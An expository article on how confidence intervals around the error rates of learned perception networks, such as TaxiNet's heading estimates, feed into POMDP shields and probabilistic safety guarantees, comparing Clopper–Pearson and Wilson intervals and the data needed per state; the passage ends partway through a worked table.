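# Confidence intervals on the observation probabilities of learned perception, and the safety guarantees that rest on them

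## How a perception network becomes a table of probabilities

Autonomous systems with learned perception, such as self-driving cars and some experimental aircraft, use a neural network to estimate their situation, then act on that estimate. The networks make mistakes, and a wrong estimate can lead to a wrong steering command. Researchers in formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems from mathematical models, want to bound how often such mistakes cause harm. To do so, they need a model of the network's errors, and a simple option is a table of error rates estimated from labelled images, with a confidence interval around each rate.

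### One step of a taxiing aircraft

A common test case is TaxiNet, a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway or runway. The network takes a picture from a forward-facing camera on the right wing and estimates the aircraft's sideways distance from the centre line and its heading, the angle between its nose and the line. A hand-written controller converts the two estimates into a steering command, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes the next picture.

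Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the line. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, simulated over 4,000 runs with varied starting positions, weather and times of day. They relaxed the requirement so that the aircraft had ten seconds to reach the 1.5-metre band, and the original network still met it in only 55.2% of runs. In 9.1% the aircraft left the runway. The team then gave the controller the true position in place of the network's estimate and repeated the failed cases, and every one of them succeeded. So the fault lay in perception. (Retraining helped a good deal: their best version left the runway in 0.6% of runs.)

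*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) uses a coarser model that can be followed by hand. It divides the sideways position into five bins, each 3.2 metres wide, and the heading into left, straight and right. A distance beyond 8 metres or an angle beyond 35 degrees counts as failure. Suppose the aircraft is on the centre line and points straight ahead. The network correctly outputs "centre" for the position but wrongly outputs "left" for the heading, which has a probability of about 0.26 in this model. The controller turns right to correct for a leftward heading that does not exist, which puts the aircraft one bin to the right of the line, pointing right. A correct output at the next step would bring it straight again. If the network instead outputs "centre" and "left" once more (probability about 0.04 from there), the controller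 turns further right and the heading passes 35 degrees. This route from a perfect position to failure takes two steps and has a probability just under 1%. The model of the aircraft's motion is crude, so the figure mainly illustrates how perception errors compound.

### Why the images are the hard part

Two numbers describe the aircraft's state in this task, but a TaxiNet image has 360 by 200 pixels in three colours, or 216,000 numbers. Some researchers use a much smaller network. In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020), the simulated aircraft takes one picture per second and the software shrinks it to 8 by 16 pixels, which still leaves 128 inputs.

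*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) explains why even 128 pixels are too many for the usual verification methods. These methods divide the input space into cells and check each one, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With ten divisions per input, two state variables give 100 cells and 128 pixels give 10^128. A verifier also has to specify which inputs the proof covers, and nobody can write down the set of all pixel patterns that look like a runway. Faster computers would not help with that. The relevant variation is often ordinary. Fremont and colleagues found that TaxiNet's tracking fluctuated through clear afternoons because the aircraft's own shadow moved across the picture; the fluctuations disappeared when they switched off shadows in the simulator. Katz and colleagues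 trained a second network to generate plausible runway images from a given state. This makes a proof feasible, but the proof covers only the images the generator can produce.

### The observation kernel

A different approach leaves the images out of the model. The controller never receives the picture, only the network's output, so a safety argument needs to know how often each true state leads to each output. Hold the true state fixed and let everything else vary: the light, the weather, the patch of tarmac in view. The camera then produces many different images, and the network produces a spread of outputs. The observation kernel records that spread:

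Z(o|s) = the probability that perception outputs o when the true state is s.

Each row of the kernel belongs to one true state and sums to one. A single entry is an emission probability. Păsăreanu and colleagues write the same object as α and call it a probabilistic abstraction; Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, call it the perception uncertainty model. For TaxiNet's heading output, Păsăreanu and colleagues obtained these values from 11,108 labelled images:

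| True heading | Output "straight" | Output "left" | Output "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| straight | 0.675 | 0.304 | 0.021 |
| left | 0.043 | 0.957 | 0.000 |
| right | 0.377 | 0.107 | 0.516 |

The network's output is nearly always correct when the aircraft points left, but correct about half the time when it points right. Scarbro and Mangal point out that neural perception errors need not follow the bell-shaped noise that classical control theory often assumes. A table can represent such errors because each row can have its own distribution. The table's size doesn't depend on how many parameters the network has, and anyone who can run the network on labelled images can fill it in.

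The kernel assigns the same error rates to every position inside a bin, an assumption that Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) state explicitly in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*. It also treats each step as an independent draw, so it greatly underestimates the probability of a run of errors with a shared cause, such as a shadow that spoils ten pictures in a row.

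### Beliefs, shields and model checking

With the observation kernel, the whole system can be modeled as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. An ordinary Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability T(s, a, s′) that action a moves the system from state s to state s′. A POMDP adds a set of outputs and an observation kernel, and the decision-maker receives only the outputs. The idea came from operations research, and *Planning and Acting in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1996) applied techniques from that field to choosing the best actions in a POMDP.

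Since the decision-maker never receives the state, it works with a belief, written b: a probability for every state, given all actions and outputs so far. After an action a and a new output o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b′(s′) = Z(o|s′) · Σ_s T(s, a, s′) b(s), divided by the sum of the same expression over all s′.

The inner sum gives the predicted probability of each state after the action. Multiplying by Z(o|s′) gives more weight to the states that often produce the output o, and the division makes the probabilities sum to one.

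Suppose a vehicle is in front of a stretch of road that is either clear or blocked and does not change. The starting belief is 0.5 for each state. The network outputs "clear" with probability 0.8 when the road is clear and with probability 0.3 when it is blocked. If the network outputs "clear", the weight on the clear state is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, and the weight on the blocked state is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Dividing 0.40 by the total of 0.55 gives a belief of 0.727 that the road is clear. A second "clear" would raise it to 0.877.

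A shield is a run-time filter that blocks actions not shown to be safe enough. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) credit the idea to earlier work by Bloem and others and apply it to agents that learn by trial and error. Their shield either gives the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses or corrects an unsafe choice afterwards, and it interferes as little as safety allows. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes a probabilistic version in which every action in every state has a risk, which is the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes that action and then follows the safest actions available. The shield blocks actions whose risk exceeds a threshold set by the user.

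Such a shield can be used only when the state is known. When only a belief is available, Scarbro and Mangal add up the belief in all the states where a state-based shield would allow the action, and compare the sum with a shield threshold β. Suppose driving on is acceptable only if the road is clear. After one "clear" output the sum is 0.727, so a shield with β = 0.7 lets the vehicle drive on, and one with β = 0.8 stops it until the second "clear". The sum depends on the probabilities in the kernel. If the network outputs "clear" for a blocked road at a rate of 0.4 but the table has 0.3, the correct belief after one output is 0.667, and the shield with β = 0.7 has allowed an action it should have blocked.

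Probabilistic model checking happens before the system runs. A model checker such as PRISM or Storm takes a model with a number for every probability and a property such as "the aircraft eventually leaves the taxiway", and computes the probability that the property holds. It accounts for every possible run of the model, whereas a simulator samples some of them. If the model leaves the choice of actions open, the checker finds the highest and lowest probability over all ways of choosing.

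### What a confidence interval means

The entries of a kernel are estimated from finitely many images, so they differ from the true rates by some unknown amount. Suppose the network mistakes a blocked road for a clear one at a true rate of 0.3, and a team runs it on 100 images of blocked roads. They might count 27 mistakes, or 34. From the count they compute a confidence interval, say at the 95% level, that is meant to contain the true rate.

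The 95% describes the formula's long-run success rate. If a great many teams each collected 100 such images and applied the formula, at least 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate, 0.3. Statisticians call this frequency the coverage. A single team's interval either contains the true rate or misses it, and "95% confidence" is not the probability that this particular interval contains it. Calculating that probability would also require assuming how plausible each possible rate was before seeing the data.

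Scarbro and Mangal's intervals come with a confidence λ for the whole table, which is the probability, over the random dataset, that every entry of the true kernel lies in its interval. A guarantee built on them might read "with confidence 0.95, the aircraft stays on the taxiway with probability at least 0.99". The 0.99 is a probability over future journeys, while the 0.95 is over draws of the dataset, and a manufacturer may draw only one. If that dataset produces an interval that misses the true entry, the table is wrong for every aircraft that uses it, on every journey. The proof then no longer supports the 0.99 for any of them, and flying more aircraft does not average out the error.

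### Two meanings of "calibrated"

Intervals are calibrated if their actual coverage is at least the stated coverage. Machine-learning researchers use the word in a different sense for the many networks that give each output a confidence score between 0 and 1. Such a network is calibrated if its scores match its accuracy, so about 90% of the outputs with a score of 0.9 are correct.

The two properties are independent, as the network from the road example shows. It is right on 80% of clear roads and 70% of blocked ones, so on an equal mix it is right 75% of the time. One version of the network could attach the score 0.75 to every output, and another 0.99. On that mix, the first version's scores are calibrated and the second's are badly overconfident. But the two versions give identical outputs, so they have the same kernel, and any interval computed from counts of outputs is the same for both.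 A sound formula will therefore give calibrated intervals even for the overconfident version.

It is just as easy to produce calibrated scores with an unreliable confidence interval. Suppose someone tests the version with calibrated scores on 20 images of blocked roads and reports the measured error rate plus or minus 0.01. If the true rate is 0.3, that interval contains it only when the network makes exactly 6 mistakes, which happens in about 19% of such datasets. Score calibration also depends on the mix of states, while the kernel does not. On a route where 90% of the roads are clear, the same network is right 79% of the time, so its score of 0.75 is no longer calibrated, even though the kernel is unchanged.

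### Three ways to use the rates

Researchers disagree about how far to trust the measured rates. Păsăreanu and colleagues treat them as exact in their main analysis, though they also try intervals. In the road example, exact rates give a single belief of 0.727. Scarbro and Mangal instead bound each rate by an interval and reason about the worst case within it. If the rate of false "clear" outputs could lie anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4, the belief after one such output lies between 0.667 and 0.8, and a cautious shield uses 0.667. A third approach discards the rates and tracks only the states that could have produced the outputs. Scarbro and Mangal, who attribute a shield of this kind to Carr and colleagues, accept that it is sound but argue that it can be too conservative to use. In the road example, it would never let the vehicle move, because a blocked road can always produce another "clear".

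The choice between these positions depends largely on three questions about the data: whether the intervals contain the true rates as often as claimed, whether the model includes everything that can happen, and whether the rates stay the same once the system is in use. Treating rates as exact ignores sampling error, while working with sets of states avoids the first question by using no rates. The second question matters for the heading table above, which has a zero where a left-pointing aircraft would produce the output "right". Treating that zero as the exact rate, or the output as impossible, will rule out the true state the first time the error occurs. On the third question, Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the rates stay the same. Watson and colleagues split the TaxiNet images by lighting and found that the network estimated heading correctly on 91.25% of the bright images and 53.87%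 of the dark ones. Intervals computed from bright images alone are not designed to cover that difference.

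## Treating the measured error rates as exact

The simplest of the three approaches puts each measured rate into the model as if it were the true probability. There are good reasons to do this. A test set of thousands of images gives the common error rates to within a few percentage points, and an ordinary model checker can check the resulting model in a fraction of a second. The system also never stops for a danger that exists only at the edge of an interval. In the road example, the shield with β = 0.7 would stop the vehicle if it used the worst-case belief, but that stop would be unnecessary if the measured rates are right.

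### From counts to a failure probability

Developers usually evaluate a classifier with a confusion matrix, a table that counts how many test images of each true class received each output. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) showed how to use such a matrix to build a Markov chain, a model whose state changes by fixed probabilities. Păsăreanu and colleagues then applied a similar construction to TaxiNet.

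They first counted the network's outputs for each true state in the 11,108 labelled images. The aircraft pointed straight ahead in 7,035 of the images, and the network output "straight" for 4,748 of these, "left" for 2,139 and "right" for 148. Dividing these counts by 7,035 gives the first row of the heading table. A second table covers the five sideways bins in the same way.

Next they wrote the controller and the aircraft's motion as deterministic rules. In each step of the chain, the model draws a sideways output and a heading output from the rows for the true state, looks up the steering command, and moves the aircraft. PRISM then adds up the probabilities of all paths that end in failure. The calculation took less than 0.1 seconds on a laptop, even for the longest runs they considered.

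The team also tested a run-time guard. They used a separate set of 5,554 images to extract rules that identify neuron values associated with errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. The system discards any new image that matches a rule and takes another, and it aborts if too many images in a row fail. Of the 11,108 images, 9,125 passed the guard, and the team built new tables from those.

The paper plots its failure probabilities but doesn't list the values. The published tables contain enough data to calculate them for a short run, and the last two rows below give the results for three moves from a perfect starting position.

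| | No guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Correct sideways bin | 62.4% | 65.8% |
| Correct heading | 70.0% | 76% |
| Aircraft leaves the taxiway | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| Aircraft turns past 35 degrees | 1.7% | 0.8% |

The guard improves accuracy by only a few points but halves both failure probabilities. Most of the failures occur only if the network outputs "left" when the aircraft points right, or otherwise misses the rightward heading. The guard cuts the rate of this "left" error from 0.107 to 0.048, which has little effect on overall accuracy. The failure probabilities cover only three moves. Over an unlimited run, failure is certain because it is reachable from every state in this model.

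The model probably overestimates how much retaking pictures helps. In it, each new picture has an independent 82.1% chance of passing the guard, so Păsăreanu and colleagues found an abort probability on the order of one in a million. But if a shadow makes one picture fail, the next picture will probably contain the same shadow. If the cause of a failure always lasted through all the retakes, the system would abort at the first step in about 18% of runs.

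### Two tables for one picture

The network estimates position and heading from the same picture, but the model draws the two outputs separately, so the probability of any pair is the product of one entry from each table. Păsăreanu and colleagues mention this simplification in a footnote. It assumes that a picture that causes a position error is no more likely than others to cause a heading error, and that the heading error rates are the same in every sideways bin.

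Take an aircraft in the rightmost bin that points right. It leaves the taxiway if the controller orders no turn, and there are two ways for that to happen. The network can output "centre" and "straight", or it can place the aircraft on the right but give its heading as "left". Multiplying the entries gives

0.240 × 0.377 + 0.760 × 0.107 = 0.172.

But the same two tables are compatible with any probability from 0 to 0.347, depending on which errors occur together. If every picture that produces "centre" also produces "straight", the first term rises from 0.090 to 0.240. So the true risk at this step could be twice the calculated one even if every entry in both tables were exact, and a larger test set wouldn't reveal this unless someone counted how often each pair of outputs occurred together.

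Counting pairs is possible, as the footnote suggests. But the combined table would have 15 rows and 225 entries, compared with 34 entries in total in the two separate tables, so each row would be estimated from far fewer images.

### The intervals in the TaxiNet study

Păsăreanu and colleagues used a tool called FACT to compute a confidence interval for the final failure probability from the counts behind the tables. FACT first writes that probability as an algebraic formula in the unknown rates. It then puts intervals around all the rates and searches for the lowest and highest values the formula can take.

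The team computed intervals at confidence levels from 95% to 99%, and they were narrower with the guard. Within a two-hour time limit, the team couldn't get beyond three moves, and even for three moves they had to leave out every confusion with a count of zero. When they included those confusions, FACT produced a result only for the turning failure without the guard and with two moves. The interval barely changed, but the calculation took 141 seconds instead of 6.

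The published three-move intervals therefore account for sampling error in the confusions that appeared in the test set, but they treat all other confusions as impossible.

### What a row of the table should stand for

A rate can be exact for the test set as a whole and still be wrong for the situations that matter. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2023), in *Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis*, modelled a car that must stop at a crosswalk if a pedestrian is waiting and drive on otherwise. They ran a ready-made object detector, YOLOv3, on 85 scenes from the public driving dataset nuScenes and made a separate confusion matrix for each 10-metre band of distance. Within 10 metres, the detector found only 31 of 152 pedestrians. (It had learned from a different dataset and used a single camera.)

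The car met its requirements with a probability of only around 20% at a top speed of 1 in the model's units. At low speeds, replacing the single matrix with the distance bands roughly doubled the probability. Both calculations used the same detector and images, so the difference came entirely from how the team grouped the images. Badithela and colleagues describe the single matrix as more conservative, and it was in this example. But if a detector is worse at long range, averaging over distances will overstate the safety of a fast car that has to react to distant pedestrians.

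In *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components*, Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2024) split the data by how much they trusted each output and used the error rates for each group to design a controller. In their example, a robot travels between waypoints while a network predicts whether the robot is about to collide with another moving machine. They divided 49,000 test samples by whether the network's confidence score was at least 0.8. When no collision was coming, the network was right on 95% of the high-confidence samples and 50% of the rest. A controller that receives the group along with each prediction can act on high-confidence predictions and be more careful with the others.

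The controller waits with an adjustable probability after each kind of prediction. A search looks for waiting probabilities that give at least a 0.9 probability of a collision-free journey, with the best trade-offs between safety and travel time. Replacing the network changes the error rates, and *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) extends the method to compute a new controller while the system is in use.

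Calinescu and colleagues appeal to the law of large numbers to justify using the measured rates as the true ones, since measured rates approach the true ones as the test set grows without limit. With a finite test set, however, searching for a controller creates a problem that checking a fixed one doesn't. The fastest acceptable controller may have a calculated probability of exactly the required 0.9, so a small underestimate of the network's errors would put the true probability below 0.9. The search also compares many controllers using the same estimated rates, so it favours those that happen to benefit from the estimation errors.

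### Using the network's own scores

A confusion matrix treats all "clear" outputs alike, although one may come from a sharp picture and another from fog. *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations* (Schäfers, Krale and colleagues, 2026) keeps that information by using the network's scores directly. For each image x, the classifier gives every state s a score f(s|x), and the scores sum to one. The belief update is the ordinary one with f(s′|x) in place of Z(o|s′). By Bayes' rule, the probability of image x in state s is Pr(s|x) · Pr(x) / Pr(s). Pr(x) is the same for every state, so it cancels. Schäfers and colleagues assume that all states are equally likely before anyone looks at the image, so Pr(s) cancels as well. They prove that the result matches the ordinary update if the scores equal the true probabilities Pr(s|x).

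The assumption that the states are equally likely matters. Suppose a classifier was trained on a dataset in which 90% of the roads were clear, and its scores are perfectly calibrated for that mix. With the error rates from the road example, an image that looks clear gets a score of 0.96. A vehicle that starts with a belief of 0.5 that the road is clear should then have a belief of 0.727, but this update gives it 0.96. The score already reflects the high share of clear roads in the dataset, and the update wrongly counts that share as evidence from the image.

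The method has two ways to handle an uncertain network, both based on an uncertainty value u between 0 and 1. In most of the experiments, u came from running the network repeatedly with random parts switched off. The threshold version ignores the image if u is above a limit, usually 0.1, and relies on the predicted motion and any other sensors. The weighted version mixes the scores with equal probabilities for all states, giving weight u to the equal probabilities, and ignores the image once u reaches 0.5. With two states, a score of 0.9 and u = 0.2, the mixed score is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82. If the scores and the predicted motion together rule out every state, the method resets the belief to equal probabilities, which discards everything learned so far.

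Schäfers and colleagues tested the method in simulation and measured average reward. In one task, a car should cross an intersection only if the light is green and no ambulance is coming. The basic version scored −3.57, close to the −3.32 of a planner that knew the true colour of the light and far better than the −15.4 of one that ignored the camera. A rival method that used the classifier's scores for the current image as its whole belief did slightly better, at −3.41. Remembering earlier evidence helped most when single images were less reliable. On a grid of flower photographs, where the classifier was less accurate, the rival method scored 45.1 and the new method scored 56.6.

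The team then added visual noise. The threshold version outperformed the planner that ignored the camera in every experiment, but every version's performance fell more at the intersection than elsewhere. There, the classifier was often confident but wrong on noisy images, so the uncertainty values did not reveal the errors. On the flower grid, discarding uncertain images made the results worse. The researchers suspect this is because the scores for those images still narrowed the choice to a few kinds of flower.

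Good average reward is weaker evidence than a safety guarantee, and the method gives no bound on the probability of failure. A score of 0.96 for a single image also has no count behind it, so readers can't work out its uncertainty as they can from the counts in a confusion matrix.

### Rare errors and large test sets

The main objection to treating measured error rates as exact is that a rate measured on few images can be badly wrong, and the most dangerous confusions are often rare. Suppose a network mistakes a blocked road for a clear one 1% of the time, and a team tests it on 100 images of blocked roads. The probability that they see no mistakes is 0.99^100, or about 37%. In that case they would enter a zero in the table, and the model checker would compute a zero probability of this error causing a collision.

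Defenders of exact rates can reply that the team should collect more images. With 10,000 images of blocked roads, they would expect about 100 mistakes, and the measured rate would nearly always fall between 0.8% and 1.2%. The TaxiNet study supports this reply to some extent. In the three-move calculation, the estimated probability of the turning failure is 1.7%, and ordinary sampling error in the main counts gives a range of roughly 1.5% to 2%. Sampling error matters less there than the assumption about joint errors, which could double the risk at a single step.

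But the size of the whole test set is a poor guide to the precision of the rows that matter most. Only 398 of the 11,108 images show the aircraft in the leftmost bin, next to the edge of the taxiway. Of the 3,304 images that show it in the bin just right of centre, 4 were misclassified as just left of centre, and a repeat of the test could easily have produced 2 or 6. Rarer errors may not appear at all. If an error affects one picture in 100,000, a test set of 11,108 images has about a 90% chance of containing no example of it, but with a camera that takes one picture per second, the error would occur about every 28 hours.

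## How data sets the width of the intervals

A team can work with the range of true error rates that are reasonably compatible with its count, instead of treating the measured rate as exact. The range is wider for a state with a few dozen labelled images than for one with thousands. It also has to widen as the observation kernel grows, because each additional entry adds another interval that could miss the true rate.

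### From a count to an interval

Suppose the network produces output o for k of n labelled images of state s. If the images are independent and each has the same probability p of producing o, k follows a binomial distribution. Clopper and Pearson (1934) used this distribution in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits* to find limits for p, and published charts of the results.

Their method tests every possible rate against the count. Let α be the allowed probability of a miss, which is 0.05 at the 95% level, with half of it for each side. A candidate rate is too low if it would produce k or more occurrences with a probability below α/2. It is too high if it would produce k or fewer with a probability below α/2. The interval consists of all the rates that pass both tests, so its limits L and U satisfy

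P(at least k out of n, if the rate is L) = α/2

P(at most k out of n, if the rate is U) = α/2.

Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, gives an equivalent form that is easier to compute:

L = BetaInv(α/2; k, n − k + 1)

U = BetaInv(1 − α/2; k + 1, n − k).

Here BetaInv(q; a, b) is the point between 0 and 1 below which the beta distribution with parameters a and b has probability q. The lower limit is 0 if k is 0, and the upper limit is 1 if k equals n.

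If a network is right on 90 of 100 images, the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from 0.824 to 0.951. If it makes a particular mistake on 0 of 100 images, the equation for the upper limit U becomes (1 − U)^100 = 0.025, so U = 1 − 0.025^(1/100), or about 0.036. A team that has seen no such mistakes in 100 images can therefore exclude a rate of 4% but not 3%.

The road example, with a true error rate of 0.3 and 100 images of blocked roads, shows why these intervals contain the true rate at least as often as they claim to. The interval lies entirely below 0.3 when the count is 20 or less, which has a probability of 0.0165, and entirely above 0.3 when the count is 40 or more, which has a probability of 0.0210. It therefore misses in about 3.8% of datasets, for a coverage of 96.2%. For any other rate or number of images, each kind of miss still has a probability of at most α/2, because the method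 rejects a rate only when the count falls in a tail with at most that probability. Coverage is usually above 95% because counts are whole numbers. In this example, also rejecting 0.3 at a count of 21 would raise the probability of the low-side miss to 0.029, which is over the limit of 0.025.

The argument depends on the images being independent. If a team uses 100 consecutive video frames, and the outcome is always the same within each block of ten, it has only ten independent observations. Ten observations without a mistake give an upper limit of 0.31 on the error probability, instead of the 0.036 that 100 would give.

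### The case for shorter intervals

Many statisticians consider Clopper–Pearson intervals too wide. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) compares the coverage and length of several alternatives and recommends the Wilson and Jeffreys intervals for small samples. It also shows that the usual textbook interval (the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) has erratic coverage. The textbook interval has zero width when the count is zero.

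The Wilson interval avoids that problem by calculating the standard error from each candidate rate instead of the measured one. Its limits are

(k + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± z/(n + z²) · √(k(n − k)/n + z²/4),

where z is 1.96 at the 95% level. For 90 of 100 it runs from 0.826 to 0.945, which is slightly narrower than the Clopper–Pearson interval.

The Wilson formula approximates the binomial distribution with a normal distribution, and the approximation is poor for rates near 0 or 1. Suppose a rare confusion has a true rate of 0.0017 and the team has 100 images. If the team sees one mistake, the lower limit of the 95% Wilson interval is 0.00177, just above the true rate. The interval therefore contains the true rate only if the team sees no mistakes, which happens in 84% of datasets. The Clopper–Pearson lower limit after one mistake is 0.00025, so that interval still contains the true rate, and its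 coverage at this rate is about 99%.

Even with many samples, a nominal 95% interval can contain the true rate less than 95% of the time. Thulin found that, with 250 samples and true rates from 0.01 to 0.99, this coverage could fall to about 93% for Wilson intervals and 88% for Jeffreys intervals. With 2,000 samples, neither method's minimum coverage was above 94%. *Construction of Confidence Intervals* (2018) also found that, with 100 samples, Wilson coverage was too low for rates near 0 or 1.

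Researchers who recommend the Wilson interval usually care about average coverage. *Bias, variance, and confidence intervals for efficiency estimators in particle physics experiments* (2021) recommends it because its coverage is close to the stated level and its undercoverage is mild. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends it for the success rates of AI agents and describes its coverage as near-nominal even with three runs per task. That may hold on average, but if an agent's true success rate is 6%, the interval would contain that rate in only 83% of three-run tests.

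According to Thulin, the main argument for average coverage is that coverage tends to be lowest at rates near 0 or 1, which may not interest researchers. This argument is weak for perception errors, because the rare confusions in an observation kernel have rates near 0. Scarbro and Mangal chose Clopper–Pearson intervals because their guarantee requires valid coverage for every entry, whatever the true rates are.

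Using the Clopper–Pearson interval requires only modestly more data. Thulin found that, with n images, it is wider than the main alternatives by about 1/n, almost regardless of the rate and the confidence level. For an expected width of 0.05, a team needs about 40 more images than it would with the Jeffreys interval. Widening the Jeffreys interval until its coverage never falls below the stated level tends to require even more images. In one of Thulin's examples, the widened interval needed 186 more than Clopper–Pearson. Some exact intervals are shorter than Clopper–Pearson, but with the shortest, a 90% interval need not lie inside the 95% interval from the same data.

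### How many images a state needs

The expected width of a Clopper–Pearson interval is approximately

2z · √(p(1 − p)/n) + 1/n,

so for a common output, halving the width takes about four times as many images. For an output that never appears, the upper limit is about 3.7/n at the 95% level, and halving it takes only twice as many.

| Images of the state | Interval if the output appears in 90% | Upper limit if it never appears |
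|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.555 to 0.997 | 0.308 |
| 100 | 0.824 to 0.951 | 0.036 |
| 1,000 | 0.880 to 0.918 | 0.0037 |
| 10,000 | 0.894 to 0.906 | 0.00037 |

A team can turn these calculations round to plan its data collection. To show that an error has a rate below 1%, it needs at least 368 images of the relevant state, all without that error. For errors that do appear, Thulin gives a formula for the number of images needed to reach an expected width d, given a rough guess p for the rate:

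n = [2z²p(1 − p) + 2z · √(z²p²(1 − p)² + d·p(1 − p)) + d] / d².

For a guessed rate of 0.05 and an interval width of 0.05 at the 95% confidence level, the formula gives 331 images, and an exact calculation gives 329. A wrong guess can leave the sample far too small, since a true rate of 0.5 requires nearly 1,600 images for the same width.

The n in all these formulas is the number of images of one state, so a large dataset can still produce wide intervals. In the TaxiNet test set, the upper limit on the probability of an error that never appears is 0.11% in the bin just right of centre, which has 3,304 images, and 0.92% in the leftmost bin, which has 398. Another 10,000 images in the same proportions would add only about 358 to the leftmost bin, and its upper limit would still be about 0.5%. A well-controlled aircraft rarely drifts to the edge of a taxiway, so recordings of normal operation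 will contain few examples of the states that matter most for safety.

The better remedy is to collect images of the rare states on purpose. If a team placed the aircraft in the leftmost bin and took 3,000 pictures there, the upper limit would fall to about 0.11%. Oversampling a rare state does not bias the estimates, because the kernel doesn't depend on how often each state occurs. But the new pictures need a representative mix of light, weather and anything else that affects the network.

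Describing the state more finely also widens the intervals, because it leaves less data for each estimate. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, modelled an automatic braking system and divided the distance to an obstacle into bins. Making every bin half as wide leaves about half as many images in each and makes its interval about 40% wider. The paper describes two ways to choose the bins. Bins of equal width are simple, but some can contain very few images. Bins with equal numbers of images avoid this, but they cover long stretches of road where data are sparse, and the detection rate may vary a lot within such a long bin.

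### From one entry to the whole table

A safety proof that uses the whole table of observation probabilities needs every interval to contain its true value, and 95% intervals for the individual entries do not give 95% confidence that they all do. With 16 states and 16 outputs, the table has 256 entries. If each interval missed its true value in 5% of datasets, a dataset would produce about 13 misses on average.

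The usual solution is the union bound. Let α(s,o) be the probability that the interval for state s and output o misses the true entry. The probability that at least one interval misses is at most the sum of all the α(s,o), since the sum counts a dataset with two misses twice and so can only be too high. The whole-table confidence therefore satisfies

λ ≥ 1 − Σ α(s,o).

To reach λ = 0.95, a team has to keep the sum at or below 0.05. The simplest way is to give each of the 256 entries the same allowance, 0.05/256, or about 0.0002.

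The formulas above give the wider intervals. For an output that appears in 0 of 100 images, the upper limit is now 1 − 0.0000977^(1/100), or about 0.088 instead of 0.036. For 90 of 100, the interval grows from 0.824–0.951 to 0.746–0.977. Showing that an unseen error has a rate below 1% takes 919 images instead of 368. An expected width of 0.05 at a rate of 0.05 takes about 1,100 images per state instead of 331. With 16 states, the total would be about 17,500 images if the team could spread them evenly.

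The correction grows slowly with the size of the table. After a zero count, the upper limit is approximately ln(2/α)/n, so dividing α by 256, the number of entries in the 16-state table, multiplies the limit by only about 2.5. One of the benchmarks used by Scarbro and Mangal has 82 states and 82 outputs, or 6,724 entries. With the same 5% allowance for the whole table, the limit for 0 of 100 would be about 0.118, only a third higher than the 0.088 for the smaller table, even though the larger one has 26 times as many entries. In practice, the larger table widens the intervals more by dividing the images among 82 states instead of 16, which leaves fewer images for each state.

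The union bound also makes the weakness of the Wilson interval much more serious. With an allowance of 0.0002, z is about 3.72, and one mistake in 100 images gives a Wilson lower limit of 0.00063. If the true rate is 0.0006, the team will see at least one mistake in 5.8% of datasets, and the interval will miss the true rate in all of them. The miss rate for this one entry exceeds the 5% allowed for the whole table. The misses can be tiny (0.00063 against 0.0006) and may do little harm to a particular shield, but the calculation of λ is no longer valid.

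The union bound does not assume that misses are independent. Scarbro and Mangal note that if they were, the team could use slightly larger allowances. The gain would be negligible here, because each entry's allowance would rise only from 0.000195 to 0.000200, and the limit for 0 of 100 would still round to 0.088.

Dependence between entries in the same row can narrow the intervals further. Thulin points out that the upper limit for a rate p is one minus the lower limit for 1 − p. If a detector has only two outputs, such as "obstacle" and "no obstacle", the two intervals therefore either both contain the true probabilities or both miss them, so each state needs only one allowance. Cleaveland and colleagues use a two-output detector and divide the total allowance by the number of states. For a network with many possible outputs, *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of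 Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) divides the allowance by the number of outputs in a row. That gives the stated confidence for one row, and a table of 16 rows needs a further division by 16.

Clopper–Pearson intervals are also somewhat conservative. An entry with a true rate of exactly zero always has a count of zero, so its interval always contains the true value and its allowance goes unused. Many confusions in a large table may have rates close to zero, so the true λ is probably higher than the calculated one. A team can't easily claim this extra confidence, though, because the amount depends on the unknown true rates. A team could also give a larger allowance to a state with few images, but the logarithm limits the benefit here too. Ten times the usual allowance would lower the upper limit for 0 of 100 only from 0.088 to about 0.067.

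### Using the fact that rows sum to one

Because each row sums to one, limits on some of its entries imply limits on the rest. Write L(o) and U(o) for the limits of output o in one row. Scarbro and Mangal replace them with

new lower limit = the larger of L(o) and 1 − (the sum of U over all other outputs)

new upper limit = the smaller of U(o) and 1 − (the sum of L over all other outputs).

Their worked example has two states and two outputs, o and ō:

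| True state | Output | Original interval | Tightened interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | o | 0.65 to 0.95 | 0.70 to 0.90 |
| 1 | ō | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.10 to 0.30 |
| 2 | o | 0.10 to 0.50 | 0.20 to 0.40 |
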